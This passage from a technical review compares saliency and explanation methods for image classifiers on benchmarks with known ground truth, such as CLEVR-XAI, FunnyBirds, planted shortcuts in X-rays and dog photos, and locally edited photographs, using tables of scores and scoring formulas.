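*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* uses computer-generated scenes with 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface. A network answers written questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The question determines which object matters, so the same picture can have different right explanations. The network answered 98.2% of the 39,761 simple questions correctly, and the researchers scored the maps for those answers.

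The table gives the share of importance on the target object (relevance mass), the relevance rank score for the target, and the share of importance on any object.

| Method | Mass on target | Rank score for target | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
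| Plain gradients | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

This almost reverses the result of the randomisation check, which plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed and Guided Backprop failed. About 80% of the importance Guided Backprop placed on objects was on the right one (0.58 out of 0.72), whereas a method that only traced edges would mark all the objects in a scene. The two tests measure different things, so a method can find the right object in a well-trained network even if its explanations change too little when the weights are random.

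Grad-CAM scores low partly because of small targets. For objects of at least 1,000 pixels, its mass score rises to 0.29 and its rank score to 0.55. Scores also depend on a method's settings. The mass score of Integrated Gradients falls from 0.71 to 0.27 if its baseline image is black instead of the average colour. The researchers chose each method's settings using the known answers, which nobody can do for an ordinary classifier.

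To check that the network relied on the target object, they looked separately at questions about colour, since an object's colour can be seen only on the object itself. The scores hardly changed, at 0.87 for LRP and 0.09 for Grad-CAM. They concluded that the network also relies on the target for other questions. This is plausible but a little circular, because the evidence comes from the maps being tested. For questions about shape, the network could also use the object's shadow, which the masks leave out.

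### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measured directly what their networks relied on. They designed 50 imaginary bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. A computer renders the birds, so it can leave out a beak instead of painting over it. The training images also included birds with missing parts, so such a bird is not an unusual input.

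The importance of part $j$ is the fall in the species score when the part is missing:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

where $x \setminus S_j$ is the same picture without that part. If a bird's score is 10, and it falls to 4 without the beak, 7 without the tail and 9 without the wings, the importances are 6, 3 and 1. A good saliency map should put the most importance on the beak, then the tail, then the wings. Hesse and colleagues computed the rank correlation $\rho$ between the map's order and the true order, and reported $(1+\rho)/2$, so a map with an unrelated order gets 0.5.

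The best of the 24 combinations of network and explanation method scored 0.79, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.58. Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50 scored 0.59, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.18. Many methods were much better at finding the relevant parts than at ranking them.

The overall score averages this result with two others. One measures whether the explanation covers the parts the network needs without marking irrelevant ones. The other measures whether the marked areas move to the right parts when the explanation is for a different species. The table compares two convolutional networks with a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The RISE method hides random areas of the image and records how the class score changes.

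| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gradient × input | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| LRP for transformers | – | – | 0.86 |

Grad-CAM scores about as well as Integrated Gradients on VGG16 but much worse on the other two networks. When Hesse and colleagues retrained some of the networks, the overall scores changed by less than 0.04, so chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the gap. Someone who had tested only VGG16 would have recommended Grad-CAM for the other two networks, where it does much worse.

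### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Researchers using CLEVR-XAI and FunnyBirds know where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help people who don't know there is a shortcut. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one category.

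They confirmed that a network relied on the shortcut by adding it to images that the network had placed in other categories:

$$\text{spurious score} = \frac{\text{images that switch to the shortcut's category}}{\text{images tested}}$$

If the tag switches the network's prediction to the tagged category for 180 of 200 hand X-rays, the score is 0.9. A network counted as using the shortcut if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every shortcut and category.

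For a network that uses the tag, they took the ideal map to be one that marks only the tag. They used SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, to compare this ideal map with the actual maps from that network and from a normal network given the same tagged images.

| Method | Hands, network uses tag | Hands, normal network | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
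| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps of the network that uses the tag match the ideal map fairly well, but so do the maps of the network that ignores it. For dogs, the plain gradient maps match even better for the network that ignores the tag. Someone who saw the tag highlighted in a dog photograph could easily conclude that the wrong network uses it. Some of the similarity may come from areas that are blank in both maps, which raise the SSIM score, but that would be another reason not to treat a high score as proof of a shortcut.

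The saliency methods did not reliably reveal the background blur, even when the test images contained it. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested for those concepts explicitly. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the results for the two kinds of network were statistically indistinguishable.

Someone who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the maps of the two kinds of network on untagged images, and concluded that the saliency methods give no reliable warning. Their results are less clear. For hand X-rays, the maps' similarity was 0.75 with Guided Backprop but only 0.35 to 0.39 with the other three methods, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb. Comparing two normal networks would have shown whether such a difference is unusual. *Explainer Divergence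 Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure how well explanations reveal unknown shortcuts, and reaches a more favourable conclusion about some of them.

In a separate study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The table shows the median ratings for the classifier that used a shortcut.

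| Explanation | No warning about shortcuts | Warning about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people a little more cautious, but only those who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the classifier.

These results are consistent with the experiment on digits with coloured squares, in which a low agreement score exposed a shortcut without anyone having to identify it beforehand. In that experiment, the test images contained the squares. A saliency map can't mark a tag that isn't in the image, so agreement scores can reveal an unsuspected shortcut only if it appears in the test images.

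### Locally edited photographs

Kuturin and colleagues tested explanations of an AI-image detector on real photographs, knowing which area of each they had asked an AI tool to change. They scored 15 explanation methods against that area and compared them with three guesses that ignore the detector. The table shows results for 200 photographs. Average precision measures how well an explanation map ranks altered pixels above unaltered ones. "Region ensemble" is the researchers' own method, which combines three maps.

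| Map | Average precision | Relevance mass | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region ensemble | 0.466 | 0.226 | 0.440 |
| Raw attention | 0.387 | 0.280 | 0.475 |
| Occlusion | 0.256 | 0.287 | 0.605 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.180 | 0.207 | 0.170 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.112 | 0.084 | 0.098 |
| *Centre of the image* | 0.462 | 0.216 | 0.560 |
| *Edges in the image* | 0.380 | 0.252 | 0.650 |
| *Random* | 0.170 | 0.168 | 0.075 |

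On average precision, only the region ensemble beat the centre guess, and its lead of 0.004 is far too small to mean anything. On relevance mass, four methods beat the best guess by between 0.014 and 0.035. In the pointing game, occlusion beat the centre guess by 0.045 but lost to the edges by the same amount. (RISE scored 0.800, but only five of its maps had any positive importance.)

The size of the altered area affects the comparison. For the 58 small edits, the region ensemble had an average precision of 0.336, compared with 0.290 for the centre guess. For the eight largest, the region ensemble had 0.743 and the centre guess 0.925. A large edit nearly always covers the centre, so pooling all sizes hides a possible advantage of the region ensemble on small edits.

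The bigger difficulty is that the altered area may not be the right explanation. The detector recognised only 75 of the 200 photographs as altered. It missed the edit in the other 125, so there is little reason to expect a faithful map to mark the edited area in those. An earlier version of the detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no map of that detector beat a random one in a deletion test. The editing tools also changed pixels outside the requested region. With one tool, a median of 34.5% of the changed area was outside that region, compared with about 1% or less for the other two.

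### Newer benchmarks

In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) tested the scores that researchers use to judge explanations when the right one is unknown. They planted the evidence by placing circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Every shape had the same mix of backgrounds, so the four networks, which included the vision transformer Swin-Tiny, could not use the background to tell the shapes apart. They still reached about 99% accuracy.

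They then checked which scores rose and fell with a map's similarity to the true shape. Average Drop, a common score that measures how much the class probability falls when only the marked area stays visible, did worst on both the shapes and FunnyBirds. It did badly because a map that marks the entire image gets a perfect result. ARCC, a combined score that the researchers had designed, did best on the shapes. On FunnyBirds, it did no better than ROAD, one of its three components, which compares the effect of removing the most important pixels with that of removing the least important ones.

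The rankings for vision transformers only partly agree with the older ones. LRP came first in CLEVR-XAI, and a version of it came first on the FunnyBirds transformer. Grad-CAM came last in CLEVR-XAI and did badly on the FunnyBirds transformer and the AI-image detector, which also uses a transformer. Integrated Gradients did well in CLEVR-XAI and FunnyBirds, but its overlap with the edited areas was close to random. The edited areas are the least certain of these known answers, so this result is weak evidence against the method. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 methods on eight convolutional networks and transformers. However, its reference regions are object masks on ImageNet photographs, so a mismatch could come from either the method or a network that uses the background.

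Newer benchmarks test concept-based explanations. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) uses artificial images with 16 abstract patterns as concepts. Two logical rules define each of the three categories, and every image satisfies exactly one rule, so researchers can check the category, the concepts and the rule separately. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generate datasets for concept bottleneck models, controlling the choice of concepts and the quality of the labels so that they can tell whether a failure comes from the model's design or its data. Both benchmarks evaluate models that use concepts, so they neither confirm nor contradict the older rankings of saliency methods.

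### From synthetic scenes to photographs and scans

Visual realism may matter less than it seems. Hesse and colleagues also tried real backgrounds and textured body parts, and their results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions. But those backgrounds were irrelevant by design. In ordinary photographs, the background often helps to predict the category, and the object itself has many overlapping clues. Hesse and colleagues recommend using FunnyBirds alongside tests on natural images.

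One compromise is to build the test from real photographs. Fresz and colleagues arrange four pictures in a square, and the experimenter knows which ones show the target category, such as "tabby" or "sports car". This still assumes that evidence for a category appears only in pictures of that category, which could be false if, say, a road in another picture counts towards "sports car". Fresz and colleagues also describe another group's stricter version, which gives each picture its own classifier head. Each head receives information from only one picture, so any importance an explanation assigns elsewhere is definitely an error.

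For medical images, the planted tags of Adebayo and colleagues are more realistic than synthetic scenes, because everything else in the X-ray is real. But a tag, which the explanations could mark, is an easy case because it is visible and has a clear location. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. A scanner may affect the whole image, like the blur that the explanations missed. Success with planted tags is therefore weak evidence that a method can find the shortcuts that hospitals should worry about most.

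Failures on these tests generalize to real images somewhat better than successes do. If a method misses a large, visible clue that a network demonstrably uses, we have little reason to trust it on a complicated scan. But how widely a failure applies depends on its cause. Grad-CAM's trouble with small objects in CLEVR-XAI is relevant to small tumours, but much less relevant to a photograph in which a single dog fills most of the frame.

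### When several answers are right

A network can often solve a task in more than one way, even when the researcher designed every image. Suppose a FunnyBirds species is the only one with its combination of beak and wings, and also the only one with its combination of tail and feet. One of the tests by Hesse and colleagues compares the marked parts $P$ with every sufficient set $P'_i$ and keeps the best match:

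$$\max_i \frac{|P \cap P'_i|}{|P'_i|}$$

An explanation that marks the beak and wings scores 1, and one that marks the beak and tail scores 0.5. The first explanation would score 1 even if the network actually used the tail and feet. Because this test shows only that the explanation describes a possible solution, Hesse and colleagues combine it with tests that remove parts.

Removing one part at a time can also give the wrong answer, as it can with units. If either the beak or the tail alone is enough for the network, both get an importance of 0. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a simplified model that handles each part separately. An experimenter could try all 32 combinations of five parts, but a photograph divided into 30 regions has more than a billion combinations.

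The more complex questions in CLEVR-XAI have the same ambiguity. To say whether two objects have the same colour, a network has to find both, and it may need to examine others on the way. The study therefore scored each map against several masks. LRP's mass score was 0.82 for the objects the question singles out and 0.91 for all the objects involved in any step of working out the answer. The scores changed with the mask, but the ranking of the methods stayed largely the same.

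The right saliency map also depends on what the user wants to know. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" Fur texture may separate the two breeds but be irrelevant to why the network classified the image as a dog rather than a cat. In FunnyBirds, a distinctive beak may explain why the network scored one species above most of the others, but not why it scored that species above another with the same beak.
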